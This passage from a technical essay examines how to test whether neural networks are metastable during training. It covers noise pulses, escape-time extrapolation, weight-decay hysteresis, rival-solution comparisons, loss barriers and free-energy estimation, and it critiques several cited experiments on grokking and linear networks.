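4. Check whether its behaviour has changed, using the criterion for leaving that we chose beforehand.

The return to the original settings matters because stronger noise raises the loss of any network, so a copy can look different during the pulse without leaving its phase.

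In *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2023) trained a three-layer linear network to fill in the missing entry of a 2×2 matrix whose other entries were 1, 0.25 and 1. If the matrix has rank 1, meaning its rows are multiples of each other, the missing entry must be 4. Gradient descent usually ends at a rank-2 solution instead, with a small number there. Wang and Jacot trained the network with a high learning rate and strong weight decay, and branched off copies with lower values of both. Copies made after about step 2,000 recovered the missing entry, but earlier ones did not. In a second experiment they alternated between the high and low settings, and all five runs jumped to the rank-1 solution during a period with the high settings, when training was noisier.

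The test also needs a control, in which we apply the same pulse to networks we believe are in equilibrium. If the control networks leave their initial state as often as the suspect ones, the pulse is too strong to distinguish the two groups.

Doubling the learning rate η and halving the batch size B both raise the noise by doubling η/B, so comparing their effects is another useful check. If noise drives the escape, the wait should be the same in both cases when we measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If only the higher learning rate leads to an escape, the step size is probably responsible.

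### Escape times in a linear network

The main evidence for extrapolating escape times comes from Ersoy and Wiesner's three-layer linear networks, which train on 512 examples in batches of 64, or 8 steps per epoch. To trap a network, Ersoy and Wiesner trained it at a penalty of 0.361, just above the point where it loses the weaker of its two features, and then lowered the penalty to 0.32. At a learning rate of 0.08, this produced the delay of about 5,500 epochs.

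Their straight-line fit in B/η (R² = 0.991, effective barrier 0.15 ± 0.05) comes from five lower learning rates, between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 seeds each. They kept the batch size at 64, so they tested the dependence on learning rate but assumed the dependence on batch size.

A good straight-line fit is weaker evidence of exponential growth here than it looks. If the delay grew only as a power of 1/η, as it does for drift, the same plot at these five learning rates would still have an R² of 0.91. The measured R² does favour an exponential, but it should be compared with 0.91 rather than zero.

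The range of learning rates is a bigger problem, because the ratio of barrier to temperature changes by a factor of ten across the sweep. For the coldest networks to escape in a practical number of steps, their ratio can't have been much above 10. That puts the ratio for the hottest networks near 1, which is too low for Kramers's formula because it assumes a barrier well above the temperature. Keeping the ratio between about 3 and 10 would be better, and would allow the learning rate to vary by a factor of about three.

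The sweep is also hard to reconcile with the escape time of 5,500 epochs at a learning rate of 0.08. Even without exponential slowing, a network at 0.005 needs 16 times as many steps to move as far, so its escape should have taken at least 88,000 epochs. At 0.0005 it should have taken at least 880,000. The trapping runs lasted 20,000 epochs. Ersoy and Wiesner don't report how long the runs in the sweep lasted, or how they counted networks that never escaped. If they left those networks out, the average escape times are too short, especially at the lowest learning rates.

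Curvature in the other directions can't explain the gap between the barrier of 0.15 and Ersoy and Wiesner's calculated minimum of 0.003 either. In the formula they use, curvature multiplies the escape time by a factor that doesn't depend on temperature, so it moves the whole line up or down without changing the slope. Using the barrier of 0.028 calculated earlier for the same network would reduce the gap from a factor of 50 to about 5. The rest may come from converting η/B into a temperature, which summarizes the noise in all 170 directions with a single number.

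Noise may have played no part in another experiment. To reproduce the usual grokking curve, with a gap between training and test error, Ersoy and Wiesner trained a trapped network on only 25 examples with a penalty of 0.0025. It learned the second feature after about 1,500 epochs. They report a batch size of 64, so unless their code draws examples with replacement, every step used all 25 examples and there was no batch noise.

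Slow growth could explain that delay. At such a low penalty, the ridge is very close to zero. If each layer had kept a weight of 0.01 for the second feature, and the feature's strength in the sample was 0.8, the weight would grow to its full size in about 1,500 steps without noise. The network's initial response to the feature would be only one millionth, so the feature would seem absent.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

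Even if the law holds exactly, extrapolation magnifies random errors. Suppose we measure average escape times at two, three and four times the original learning rate, with 50 escapes at each. The logarithm of each average then has a standard error of about 0.14. At the original rate, the predicted logarithm has a standard error of 0.51, so the 95% interval for the average escape time extends a factor of 2.7 in each direction. With 10 escapes at each rate, it extends a factor of about 9.

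Lowering the learning rate lengthens the escape time even without a barrier, because the network moves less in each step. Multiplying each escape time by the learning rate used, before taking the logarithm and fitting the line, removes this effect.

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derived the power law for squared-error losses mentioned earlier, which sets a further limit. If L₁ is the loss at the bottom of the valley and L₂ the loss at the top of the ridge, the escape time is proportional to

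(L₂/L₁)^(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)

Here h is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route, and n is the number of steep directions around the minimum. The line in B/η is still straight, so we can still extrapolate from one learning rate to another at the same checkpoint, but the line's slope is now log(L₂/L₁)/h.

This makes it risky to apply a measured barrier to another checkpoint. A climb from 0.01 to 0.02 and a climb from 0.10 to 0.11 both raise the loss by 0.01, but with equal curvature, the slope is about seven times as steep in the first case. Extrapolation also fails if the loss at the bottom keeps falling while we wait, because the ratio of the loss at the top to the loss at the bottom keeps growing. If the loss at the bottom is exactly zero, the formula predicts that the network never escapes.

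Mori and colleagues tested the formula on a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. They trained it until its loss settled near 0.035, then measured how long the loss took to climb to various higher values, averaging over 100 runs. The times followed the predicted power law with n = 9, but they chose that value because it fitted the data, after the curvatures had suggested about 10. They also measured only how long the network took to climb the side of a valley, and did not check whether it crossed into another one.

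In a two-parameter simulation in *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020), repeated 100 times, a model with constant noise also could not match SGD's success rate in escaping from a minimum, but a model whose noise grew with the loss could.

### A hotter process may prefer another phase

Raising the temperature acts like removing training samples, so it can change which phase has the lowest free energy. *Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) uses the same correspondence between temperature and sample size.

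Raising the noise can mislead because it can change which phase the posterior favours, as it does in the toy autoencoder. With 1,000 training examples, the posterior favours the 6-gon over the 5-gon. Suppose we try to move the network out of the 5-gon using SGLD at the recommended setting β = 1/log n. The effective sample size nβ is then only about 145, far below the critical size of about 600. With the tabulated losses and the prior's contribution, the free energy formula gives odds of about 1,400 to 1 in favour of the 5-gon, the phase we want the network to leave.

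A temporary rise in temperature can also make a network that was in equilibrium look as if it had been metastable. In the invented example, the simpler phase 1 and the more accurate phase 2 have equal free energy at an effective sample size of about 1,457. Suppose a network is in phase 2 and trains at a temperature of 1/3,000, where the idealized process is more likely to be in that phase. A pulse at four times the temperature lowers the effective sample size to 750. Phase 1 is then favoured by about 300 to 1, so a long pulse is likely to move the network there. When we restore the original settings, the barrier may keep it in phase 1. In that case the pulse has made the network metastable, but the change of phase looks like an escape from a metastable state.

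Lowering the temperature slowly at the end of the pulse reduces this risk. If crossings are still fast at the temperature where the favored phase changes, the network can move back before the noise becomes too weak to drive a crossing. Using the weakest pulse that produces any departures also helps, as does checking whether the network ends up in the same phase at several noise levels.

The same uncertainty affects Ersoy and Wiesner's networks, since at a penalty of 0.32 training favors the solution with both features only when the noise is high enough. In the run with the 5,500-epoch delay, the ratio η/B was sixteen times the highest value in the sweep. An escape at that noise level doesn't show which phase training would favor at lower noise.

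### When the noise vanishes

A pulse can't work if the network sits at a point where SGD has no noise. In a three-layer linear network, the gradient for each layer contains the product of the other two layers. If all the weights are exactly zero, the gradient is zero for every mini-batch, and raising the learning rate doesn't move the network. The dead units in the toy autoencoder are stuck for a similar reason.

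The problem extends to weights that are merely small. Suppose each of the three layers gives a feature a small weight s, and let g be the feature's strength in the current mini-batch. One step of SGD with penalty b multiplies s by approximately

1 − ηb + ηgs

The weight s shrinks unless gs is greater than b, where g is the feature's strength in the batch and b is the penalty. With a penalty of 0.32 and a weight of 0.1, g would have to exceed 3.2. The feature's true strength is 0.8, and in batches of 64, g typically varies by about 0.16 if the inputs and outputs have unit variance. So s shrinks at practically every step, and the noise shrinks with it.

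Wang and Jacot turned this idea into a theorem. The rank of a linear network's overall matrix corresponds to the number of features the network has learned. For linear networks with at least three layers and weight decay, they proved that SGD can always jump from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one, but has zero probability of jumping back once it is close enough to the low-rank solution. Ersoy and Wiesner report jumps in the direction the theorem rules out, from one feature to two. They list Wang and Jacot's paper in their references but don't discuss the conflict.

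| | Wang and Jacot's theorem | Ersoy and Wiesner's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the jump | To fewer features | To more features |
| Data for each step | One matrix entry, drawn with replacement | 64 of 512 examples |
| Learning rate | Below a very small bound | 0.0005 to 0.08 |
| Starting point | Surplus features already close to zero | A checkpoint trained at a higher penalty |

How SGD draws data matters mainly for jumps to lower rank. In the proof, such a jump happens when SGD draws entries from the same few columns long enough for weight decay to erase the others. Shuffling the data, as most training does, may rule out such long streaks. The result that SGD can't jump back to a higher rank doesn't depend on streaks, and Wang and Jacot expect it to hold for other losses too.

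Wang and Jacot's theorem doesn't formally cover any realistic training run, most obviously because it requires a tiny learning rate. For the width, depth and penalty in their first experiment, the conditions in the proof require a learning rate below about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, but the experiment used 0.2. These conditions are sufficient and probably far from necessary.

The same mechanism applies at any learning rate, though. If every layer of a linear network passes its signal through a single hidden direction, every mini-batch gradient is confined to that direction too, so SGD can't create a second one. By the calculation above, a small leftover weight would also decay. A fully converged network with one feature should therefore never have learned the second from batch noise alone, at either of the two penalties Ersoy and Wiesner give for these runs. Either their checkpoints were further from convergence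 than the description suggests, or something else disturbed the weights.

The spread of the 50 escape times and the size of the second feature's weights at the start of each run would help distinguish chance crossings from slow growth.

The theorem also affects which network should be called metastable. Wang and Jacot conclude that SGD, if run forever, would end up near solutions of rank 1 or lower, even when these fit the data badly. They argue that the usual comparison with a particle in a hot fluid is therefore misleading, since such a particle can always jump back and spends more time where the loss is low. If they are right, the one-feature network is closer to the long-run equilibrium of SGD than the two-feature network, even though the one-feature network has the higher loss at a low penalty.

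That equilibrium may be out of reach in practice. In the 2×2 example, two of the three known entries share a column. Weight decay needs roughly 50 steps to erase the other column, and the probability of drawing only from the shared column for 50 steps in a row is about 1.6 in a billion. The observed jump came after only about 2,000 steps, so it must have happened by a more likely route than the one in the proof. Wang and Jacot acknowledge that the average waiting time can be absurdly large.

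To find out whether vanishing noise is holding a network in place, we can add noise to the weights. At each step, every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with variance 2ηT, where η is the learning rate and T is the chosen temperature. This noise has the same variance everywhere, so it never vanishes. If the network leaves at a low T but stays under stronger batch noise, the barrier is passable and SGD lacks the noise to cross it. The waiting time with added noise is then a poor guide to the wait under the original training.

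### Escape or push

A network may also leave its phase because the pulse made that phase unstable. In a direction with curvature h, plain gradient descent overshoots the minimum by more at each step if the learning rate exceeds 2/h. The largest curvature in Mori and colleagues' digit network was 95.6, which gives a limit of about 0.021. Above that rate, the network would move away from its minimum even without noise, whether or not a better phase existed.

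Weight decay can lower the curvature at which training becomes unstable, which is usually taken to be 2/η for learning rate η. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026), multilayer perceptrons with enough weight decay settled at a curvature far below 2/η. A learning rate that looks safe under the 2/η limit may therefore still push a network out of its minimum.

The simplest check is to repeat the pulse with the full dataset at every step and the same learning rate. This removes the batch noise but keeps the large steps, so if the network still leaves, the noise wasn't necessary.

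Changing the penalty during a pulse causes a similar problem. When Wang and Jacot raised the learning rate, they also raised the weight decay from 0.001 to 0.1, and the stronger penalty reshaped the loss landscape. Their experiment shows that such a pulse can lead to a better solution, but not that noise at the original penalty would ever have done so.

| Result of the pulse | Likely explanation | Next check |
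|---|---|---|
| Suspect networks leave and stay away, while controls remain | The suspect phase is metastable under training | Use a weaker pulse and cool slowly, in case the hot process preferred the new phase |
| Suspect networks and controls both leave | The pulse is too strong | Halve the increase in noise |
| Networks leave but come back at the original settings | The original phase is preferred at the original noise level, or they never fully left it | Run noise-free descent from weights saved during the pulse |
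| Networks leave even with the full dataset | The larger steps pushed them out | Lower the batch size and keep the original learning rate |
| Waits grow as a power of 1/η and vary little between copies | Drift or slow growth from a saddle | Follow the gradient on the full dataset |
| No network leaves | The barrier is high, or the noise vanishes | Add noise directly to the weights |

The first result is much stronger if the escape times also fall on a straight line when plotted against B/η and vary widely between copies at each noise level. Even then, it supports only a claim about training and doesn't establish which solution has higher posterior probability.

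### Sweeping the weight decay up and down

We can also test for metastability by gradually raising the weight decay and then lowering it again. Starting from a trained network, we raise the weight decay a little, train until the loss settles, and repeat until the network loses a learned feature. Then we lower the weight decay in the same steps. If the feature disappears at one weight decay and returns only at a much lower one, a plot of the feature's strength against weight decay shows a hysteresis loop. Between those two values, networks with identical settings can be in different phases, depending on whether the weight decay was raised or lowered to get there.

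Physicists use such loops to detect two coexisting phases. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) applies the method to models that learn a probability distribution. It adds a bias that favours one of two clusters of probability, then varies it. Whichever way the bias changes, the system switches clusters late, staying in the old one for a while after the other has become more probable.

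As the penalty rises in the three-layer linear network, the weaker feature can survive past 0.295, where the solutions with and without it have equal loss, until the solution that includes it disappears at 0.351. When the penalty is lowered again, a network trained without noise never recovers the feature, because ignoring it remains a local minimum. Ladewig and colleagues expect noise to allow rare escapes from that minimum, which would let the network recover the feature and close the hysteresis loop.

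Where the loop closes depends on how long we wait at each penalty. For small b, the barrier in this network is approximately b³/1.28, so halving the penalty lowers the barrier by a factor of eight. Suppose the noise is uniform and the network jumps when the barrier is 10 times the temperature. If we sweep ten times more slowly, it can jump when the barrier is about 12.3 times the temperature, where the penalty is only 7% higher. A loop caused by a barrier therefore narrows very little when we slow the sweep.

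Repeating a sweep with longer waits can identify false loops, which appear when a network responds slowly without any barrier. Two-layer linear networks have no coexisting phases of this kind, but Ladewig and colleagues show that the weights for a feature fade only as 1/(2√t) exactly at the transition, where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weights would take 250,000 steps to fall to 0.01. A sweep that moves on too early would show different curves in the two directions, and the difference would shrink steadily with longer waits.

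Ersoy and Wiesner's sweep covers only one side of a loop. They changed the penalty in steps of 0.01 and found jumps at 0.36 and 0.42, close to the calculated values of 0.351 and 0.411 at which the two features vanish. One appendix describes the sweep as running upwards from zero, and another as running downwards. The jumps fit an upward sweep, since on the way down a feature should normally reappear at a lower penalty than the one at which it vanished. The trapping experiments provide some evidence for the other side, because networks that came from a higher penalty stayed without the second feature for thousands of epochs.

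An earlier comparison comes closer to showing both sides. In *Geometry of Learning*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) swept a network through the penalties and also trained fresh networks at each one. The swept and fresh networks changed phase at different penalties, as expected if two phases coexist. But fresh networks are an imperfect substitute for a downward sweep, because their random initial weights may lie outside both phases.

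In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Licha and Wiesner (2025) trained nonlinear classifiers with two hidden layers on handwritten digits and swept the penalty upward. They found five marked jumps in the error, and at each one the network lost its ability to recognize particular digits. Three networks with different starting weights gave practically identical curves, and so did a tenfold higher learning rate.

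That last result suggests noise had little to do with the jumps. If noise had carried the networks over barriers, the higher learning rate should have made them jump at lower penalties. More likely, each phase lasted until its solution disappeared or became unstable. Ersoy and colleagues note that the jump typically comes after the point of equal loss, which fits this explanation. Without a downward sweep, though, we can't tell how wide the region of coexistence is.

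To use a loop as a test, we need to know whether the network's original penalty lies inside it. If it lies outside, only one of the two phases lasts long there, so this pair can't explain a stall. If it lies inside, both phases can persist and the network may be metastable, but the loop doesn't show which phase has the lower loss. At a penalty of 0.32, for instance, a linear network that ignores the weaker feature can be inside the loop and still have the lower loss.

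## Starting from the rival solution and comparing both sides

To find out which of two coexisting phases training prefers, we can take a network from each and give both the same further training.

In a small model, we can sometimes write down the rival solution's weights, as with the 6-gon in the toy autoencoder. In a larger one, a run with another seed may have found it, or a different learning rate may lead to it. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports that on modular addition, near the critical amount of data, low learning rates led to the generalizing solution more often than high ones. Training at high rates reached solutions with a larger value of the function that training maximizes in the paper's theory, so near that amount of data the generalizing network may be the trapped one. We can also get a rival solution by training a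 network on more data and then cutting the dataset back.

Wherever the rival came from, we have to train it on the suspect network's data, with the same penalties, batch size and learning rate, until its loss levels off. Then we make 20 or more copies of each network and continue training them.

| Copies of the suspect | Copies of the rival | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Convert | Stay | Supports the claim that the suspect is metastable under training |
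| Stay | Convert | Training prefers the suspect's phase to this rival |
| Convert | Convert | The phases exchange freely, and neither holds a network for long |
| Stay | Stay | The ranking remains open |

If copies leave at constant rates and there are only two phases, the rates also give the ranking under the training process. In a very long run, the flows in the two directions balance, so

time in rival's phase / time in suspect's phase = (rate of leaving suspect's phase) / (rate of leaving rival's phase)

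Suppose 10 of 20 suspect copies convert during a total of 700,000 steps of waiting, a rate of about 14 per million steps. If none of the rival's 20 copies converts during a total of a million steps, its rate is below 3 per million at 95% confidence. Although every conversion went toward the rival, this shows only that the long-run odds in its favor are at least about 5 to 1. The preferred solution may also have the higher loss, because in linear networks with weight decay, SGD's noise can vanish at one solution and not the other.

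### A grokked network with less data

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, came close to running this test on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113. They argue that weight decay favours whichever solution produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while the generalizing solution needs no change, so weight decay should favour memorizing below some critical dataset size.

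In "Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency", Varma et al. trained networks on the full dataset until they generalized, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero, a drop they call ungrokking. The size below which this happened hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay, as their theory predicts.

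Grokked networks kept a test accuracy of 70% with about 800 to 1,000 training examples, but networks that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach it. Between those sizes, generalizing and memorizing solutions can both last a long time on the same data. The memorizing networks in this range are good candidates for metastability, since some runs from random weights eventually generalized.

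The width of this range is uncertain. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and many stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing. They guess that more of them would have generalized with longer training, which would lower the figure of 2,000. The grokked networks had also trained on the sums that were later used as test examples. Weight decay should erase any memory of those sums, but holding some out from the start would remove the doubt.

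The same approach could help explain why the regression transformers with 362 or more tasks to memorize stayed at ridge regression. We could take a transformer that has specialized to 128 tasks and gradually add tasks until it has 362. If it kept a specialized solution with a lower loss than ridge regression, a lack of capacity could no longer explain why the original 362-task transformer stayed at ridge regression.

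### Barriers along a path

When neither side converts, we can look at the loss between the two solutions. The simplest path is a straight line in weight space. The usual measure, which *BUMP* (2026) takes from Frankle and colleagues, is

barrier = highest loss on the line − average loss of the two endpoints

This definition assumes that the endpoints have nearly equal losses. For metastability, we should subtract the loss of the network that has to escape. In the linear network with a penalty of 0.25, the ridge has a loss of 0.333, and the usual definition gives a barrier of about 0.033. But the network that ignores the weaker feature has a loss of 0.320, so it has to climb 0.013, while the network that has learned it has a loss of 0.281 and has to climb 0.052.

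A straight line can also show a barrier between two copies of the same solution. Reversing every arrow of the 6-gon leaves the autoencoder's output unchanged. Halfway along the line from the original to the reversed copy, every arrow has length zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. Its loss there is 1/3, compared with 0.048 at both ends. This barrier of 0.285 is irrelevant to metastability, because crossing it doesn't lower the loss.

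In most networks the main symmetry of this kind is permutation. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10^1,166 orderings, and two networks trained from different seeds will almost never end up with the same one. Averaging their weights then mixes neurons that have unrelated roles. We therefore have to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible before measuring the loss along the line between them.

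*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that straight lines between networks usually cross high loss, but often don't once researchers account for symmetries. Transformers need more than permutations. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) matched networks over a broader set of symmetries and reduced the barrier between Vision Transformers to zero on two standard image datasets. However, it measured the barrier on test data. A metastability test needs the training loss, including all penalties, and should use only symmetries that leave this total unchanged. Permutations meet this requirement, but doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones usually changes the weight-decay penalty, even though it preserves the function.

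Any single path gives only an upper bound on the lowest barrier. If the loss rises by 0.5 along the straight line between two networks, it might rise by only 0.01, or not at all, along a curved path. Better alignment of the networks might also reduce or remove the rise along the straight line. If the loss never rises along some path, there is no loss barrier between those two solutions.

In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) searched for lower-loss paths with an algorithm that treats a path as a chain of networks joined by springs. The algorithm lowers each network's loss by moving the network at right angles to the chain, and adds more networks wherever the loss between neighbours is too high. It found paths with no loss barrier between independently trained image classifiers, and the loss along these paths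 was often lower than at their ends.

Even so, when Di Carlo and colleagues placed networks partway along a path, the networks moved back to the nearest end. They trained the networks with ordinary SGD and projected them back onto the path after every 15 steps. The networks returned faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, and some moved towards higher loss. The valley around the path was narrower in the middle, so noise pushed the networks towards the wider ends, as in Larsson's model of drift.

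We can calculate the strength of this push for a valley with loss ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the floor and g is the curvature across it. At temperature T, averaging over x gives an effective potential of

(T/2) log g(y)

The paper's formula omits the factor of ½, so it doubles the barrier. If the curvature in one direction across the valley quadruples by the halfway point, that direction adds a barrier of only 0.69T. A thousand such directions add 693T, which noise would practically never cross, even though the loss is constant along the valley floor. Measuring the loss along the path can't reveal this entropy barrier.

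The experiment shows such barriers on the paths the algorithm found. Other paths may be wider, and SGD left the path in other directions when it ran without the projection. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their way of finding paths may bias the result.

Branches from a single checkpoint are easier to compare because their neurons are usually in the same order. In another experiment, Di Carlo and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same batches up to some epoch and on different batches afterwards. The later the split, the lower the loss barrier between the finished networks. For some later splits, curvature still rose between the two networks even though loss no longer did.

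### Measuring the free-energy difference

A path between the two phases is little help in determining which has more posterior weight. The differences in loss and LLC give the leading terms of the free energy difference, but they omit constants that can change the result when the phases are close. We can estimate those constants by sampling if we connect each phase to a distribution whose free energy we already know.

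The localization penalty from LLC estimation provides such a connection. At a very high strength Γ, the sampler stays so close to the trained weights w\* that its distribution is nearly Gaussian, and we can calculate its free energy F(Γ) by hand. For d parameters it is

F(Γ) ≈ nL(w\*) − log prior(w\*) + (d/2) log(Γ/2π)

Thermodynamic integration then removes the penalty gradually. *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation* (2025) gives the general formula, which for this penalty becomes

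F(0) = F(Γ) − ½ ∫₀^Γ (mean of |w − w\*|² at strength γ) dγ

The sampler has to use the prior and the full sample size n, and stay in the phase throughout. Doing the same for the rival solution and subtracting gives the free-energy difference, including the constants.

The formula requires the chain to reach equilibrium at every γ. Annealed importance sampling relaxes this requirement. It changes γ in small steps, lets the chain move after each one, and adds up the changes in energy that the steps cause. Physicists call the total the work, W. Jarzynski's equality, which *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) presents as a way to get free-energy differences from individual trajectories, is

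exp(−ΔF) = average of exp(−W)

Because of the exponential, the average of W itself is never below ΔF. Running the process backwards gives a limit on the other side:

−(average W when tightening) ≤ ΔF ≤ (average W when loosening)

In a small example, the total stiffness along one direction, from the loss and the penalty together, falls from 400 to 100. The true change in free energy is −½ log 4 ≈ −0.693. If the chain equilibrates fully after each step, the expected results are as follows.

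| Number of steps | Estimate from loosening | Estimate from tightening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.375 | −1.500 |
| 10 | −0.647 | −0.743 |
| 100 | −0.688 | −0.698 |

The estimates from the two directions converge on the true value, but the gap between them adds up across parameters. With a thousand parameters, 100 steps leave a gap of 9.6 units, enough to hide odds of more than 10,000 to 1. A chain that moves too little after each step widens the gap further, so disagreement between the two estimates reveals a sampler that has not equilibrated.

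*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) developed this check for whole posteriors. Its forward runs start from the prior and gradually switch on the data, and its backward runs start from the posterior and gradually switch the data off. Each run estimates the log probability of the data. The probability that a forward run's estimate exceeds the true value by more than b is below e^(−b), which is less than 1% for b = 5. The same bound applies to the probability that a backward run's estimate falls more than b below the true value, provided that the run starts from an exact sample of the posterior.

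Nobody has an exact posterior sample for real data. Grosse and colleagues get one for simulated data by drawing parameters from the prior and generating a dataset from them, which makes those parameters an exact posterior sample for that dataset. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) adds a protocol for checking whether results on simulated data carry over to real data. For a neural network, the simulated and real cases may differ a lot, because weights drawn from the prior rarely resemble a trained solution.

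Comparing two known phases is easier. The loosening runs can start from nearly exact Gaussian samples, and the tightening runs need samples only from within one phase. But if both sets of runs miss the same part of the phase, they can give the same wrong answer.

Sampling can easily miss part of a region in high dimensions, where most of the volume can lie in long, thin corners. Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*, measured the volume of cubes with chains held to the centre by springs of different stiffness. The chains regularly exchanged positions, so one stuck in a corner could get out. In 500 dimensions the error in the volume stayed below 10%, or about 0.1 in free energy. Plain random sampling with 100 million points had already failed at 30 dimensions. A cube is an easy test case, though, because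 checking whether a point is inside takes almost no time. For the basins of a complicated landscape, the method has to follow the slope downhill after every proposed step, which typically takes hundreds of evaluations. For a network, each evaluation would be a pass through the training data.

The closest work on trained networks is Bae and Jeong's *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026). They measured how much low-loss volume lies at each distance from a trained solution, in networks of about 2,500 parameters. Their sampler starts with directions spread over a sphere around the solution and gradually gives more weight to those with low loss. On perceptrons, single-layer classifiers with 40 to 320 weights, its results approached those of an independent theoretical calculation as the number of weights grew.

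On handwritten digits with random labels, the volume shrank steeply near the solution and then grew again over a range of larger distances. Bae and Jeong found that training accuracy did not recover farther out, which counts against reading this growth as a rival phase. They multiplied the average loss by 100, rather than by 512 as in a posterior for their 512 examples, so poorly fitting networks counted for much more. They didn't compare the free energies of two phases.

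### Overlap between independently trained networks

Comparing many pairs of networks trained from different seeds might show whether the networks fall into several distinct groups of solutions. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, tried this on addition modulo 113. They trained 16 networks on each of 25%, 30% and 40% of the sums, and another 16 as a control with random labels. With real labels, none of the networks grokked at 25%, 11 did at 30%, and all 16 did at 40%. But each training fraction also used a different random split, so the study can't separate the effect of the fraction from the effect of the split.

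They compared overlaps only at 40%, where every network grokked. For each of the 120 pairs of networks, they aligned the weights and calculated their normalized dot product, once on the memorization plateau and once after grokking. The standard deviation of the overlaps rose by a factor of about 5.6, from 0.0044 to 0.0247.

The alignment was faulty. It reordered neurons by their weights but left the biases in their old positions, so the reordered network computed a different function. It also ignored symmetries inside the attention heads. The test meant to catch such errors missed them because it used the same faulty operation to scramble a network and restore it, so the restoration was perfect. Comparing the network's outputs before and after reordering would have revealed the mistake.

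Opus and Lu planned to test whether the overlaps had split into several peaks, but they report the result as undetermined because a later simulation suggested that the test had no power to detect a split of the size they simulated. The wider spread may be real, or alignment may have worked better for some pairs after grokking. They also didn't measure overlaps in the control at matching epochs, so continued training with weight decay could have widened the spread without any change of phase.

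Even with correct alignment, overlap would be ambiguous in another way. Varma and colleagues note that generalizing networks can solve modular addition with different sets of frequencies, depending on the seed. Pairs that share frequencies would presumably overlap more, so the distribution of overlaps could have several peaks even if every network generalizes. Overlap can help find candidate phases, but it doesn't rank them.

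### Jumping to a distant solution

If a network is stuck in a phase because small steps can't leave it, larger jumps might help. Chan and colleagues borrowed a method from simulations of glass, in which exchanging particles of different kinds speeds up relaxation. Whenever a transformer's path through weight space became nearly straight, they exchanged the values of random pairs of parameters within a layer. They undid the exchange only if the training loss rose above its value at the start of training.

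With swaps, the networks generalized after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for ordinary training with AdamW. The swaps were not the only difference, because the networks with swaps used Adam without weight decay. But Adam with only the tiny probe noise was slower than both, so the swaps themselves probably helped.

These jumps are large. At the recommended setting, each round moves about 2% of a layer's parameters. If the values are independent and average zero, this displaces the layer's weight vector by about a fifth of its length. The swaps don't change that length, so they don't help simply by shrinking the weights.

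The result shows that disruption can make generalization happen earlier. Exchanging values may not be essential, since adding large Gaussian noise to the weights had a similar effect. The faster transition also does not prove that there was a barrier, because a large displacement can shorten slow movement across a flat region of the loss too.

The acceptance rule is another reason the swaps can't be used to rank the phases. If the prior treats the parameters alike, a sampler of the posterior would accept a swap that raises the average loss by ΔL with probability exp(−nΔL), where n is the number of training examples. This task has about 3,100, so a rise of only 0.01 would be accepted about 2 times in 100 trillion. Chan and colleagues accepted much larger rises, so their method is a way to search for a rival solution. Applying the same swaps to networks that have already generalized would show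 whether the disruption favours one direction.

### The rival nobody has found

All of these comparisons need a second solution, and researchers have made most of them only on fairly small models.

| Comparison | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|
| Training after cutting the dataset | One-layer transformers |
| Straight lines after alignment | Vision Transformers with embeddings of 256 and 512 numbers; GPT-2 |
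| Optimized low-loss paths | An image classifier with about 2.7 million parameters |
| Free energy from spring-tethered chains | Cubes of up to 1,000 dimensions and packings of 64 disks, but not networks |
| Bidirectional Monte Carlo | Clustering, low-rank and binary-attribute models |
| Low-loss volume around a solution | Networks of about 2,500 parameters |
| Overlap between seeds | Transformers with 227,313 parameters |
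| Parameter swapping | One-layer transformers |

If a network stays where it is for a long time, finding a better solution is enough to show that it is metastable. Finding a worse solution rules out only that rival, because a network can be better than every known alternative and still be metastable with respect to one that nobody has found.

Better sampling doesn't remove this problem. Grosse and colleagues' argument implies that to put a lower limit on the free energy of everything outside a phase, we would have to "demonstrate the absence of any additional probability mass". Their backward runs can do this only because they start from an exact sample. If the runs start from an approximate sampler that has missed an important region, the supposed upper limit on the total probability can be too low.

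We can at least calculate a limit on how low an unknown rival's free energy could be. The prior's total probability is 1, so no phase can have a free energy below n times the lowest possible loss. In the invented example with 3,000 samples, phase 2 has an LLC of 7 and a complexity term of about 56. Even if phase 2 had the lowest possible loss, an undiscovered solution with the same loss could have up to e^56 times its posterior weight. For a large network, the complexity term can be in the thousands or millions, so the limit rules out very little.

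In the linear network with weight decay, we know the equilibrium because we can solve for every rival solution. When we can't do this, a report that no better solution was found should list the seeds, schedules, datasets and constructions that produced the rivals.
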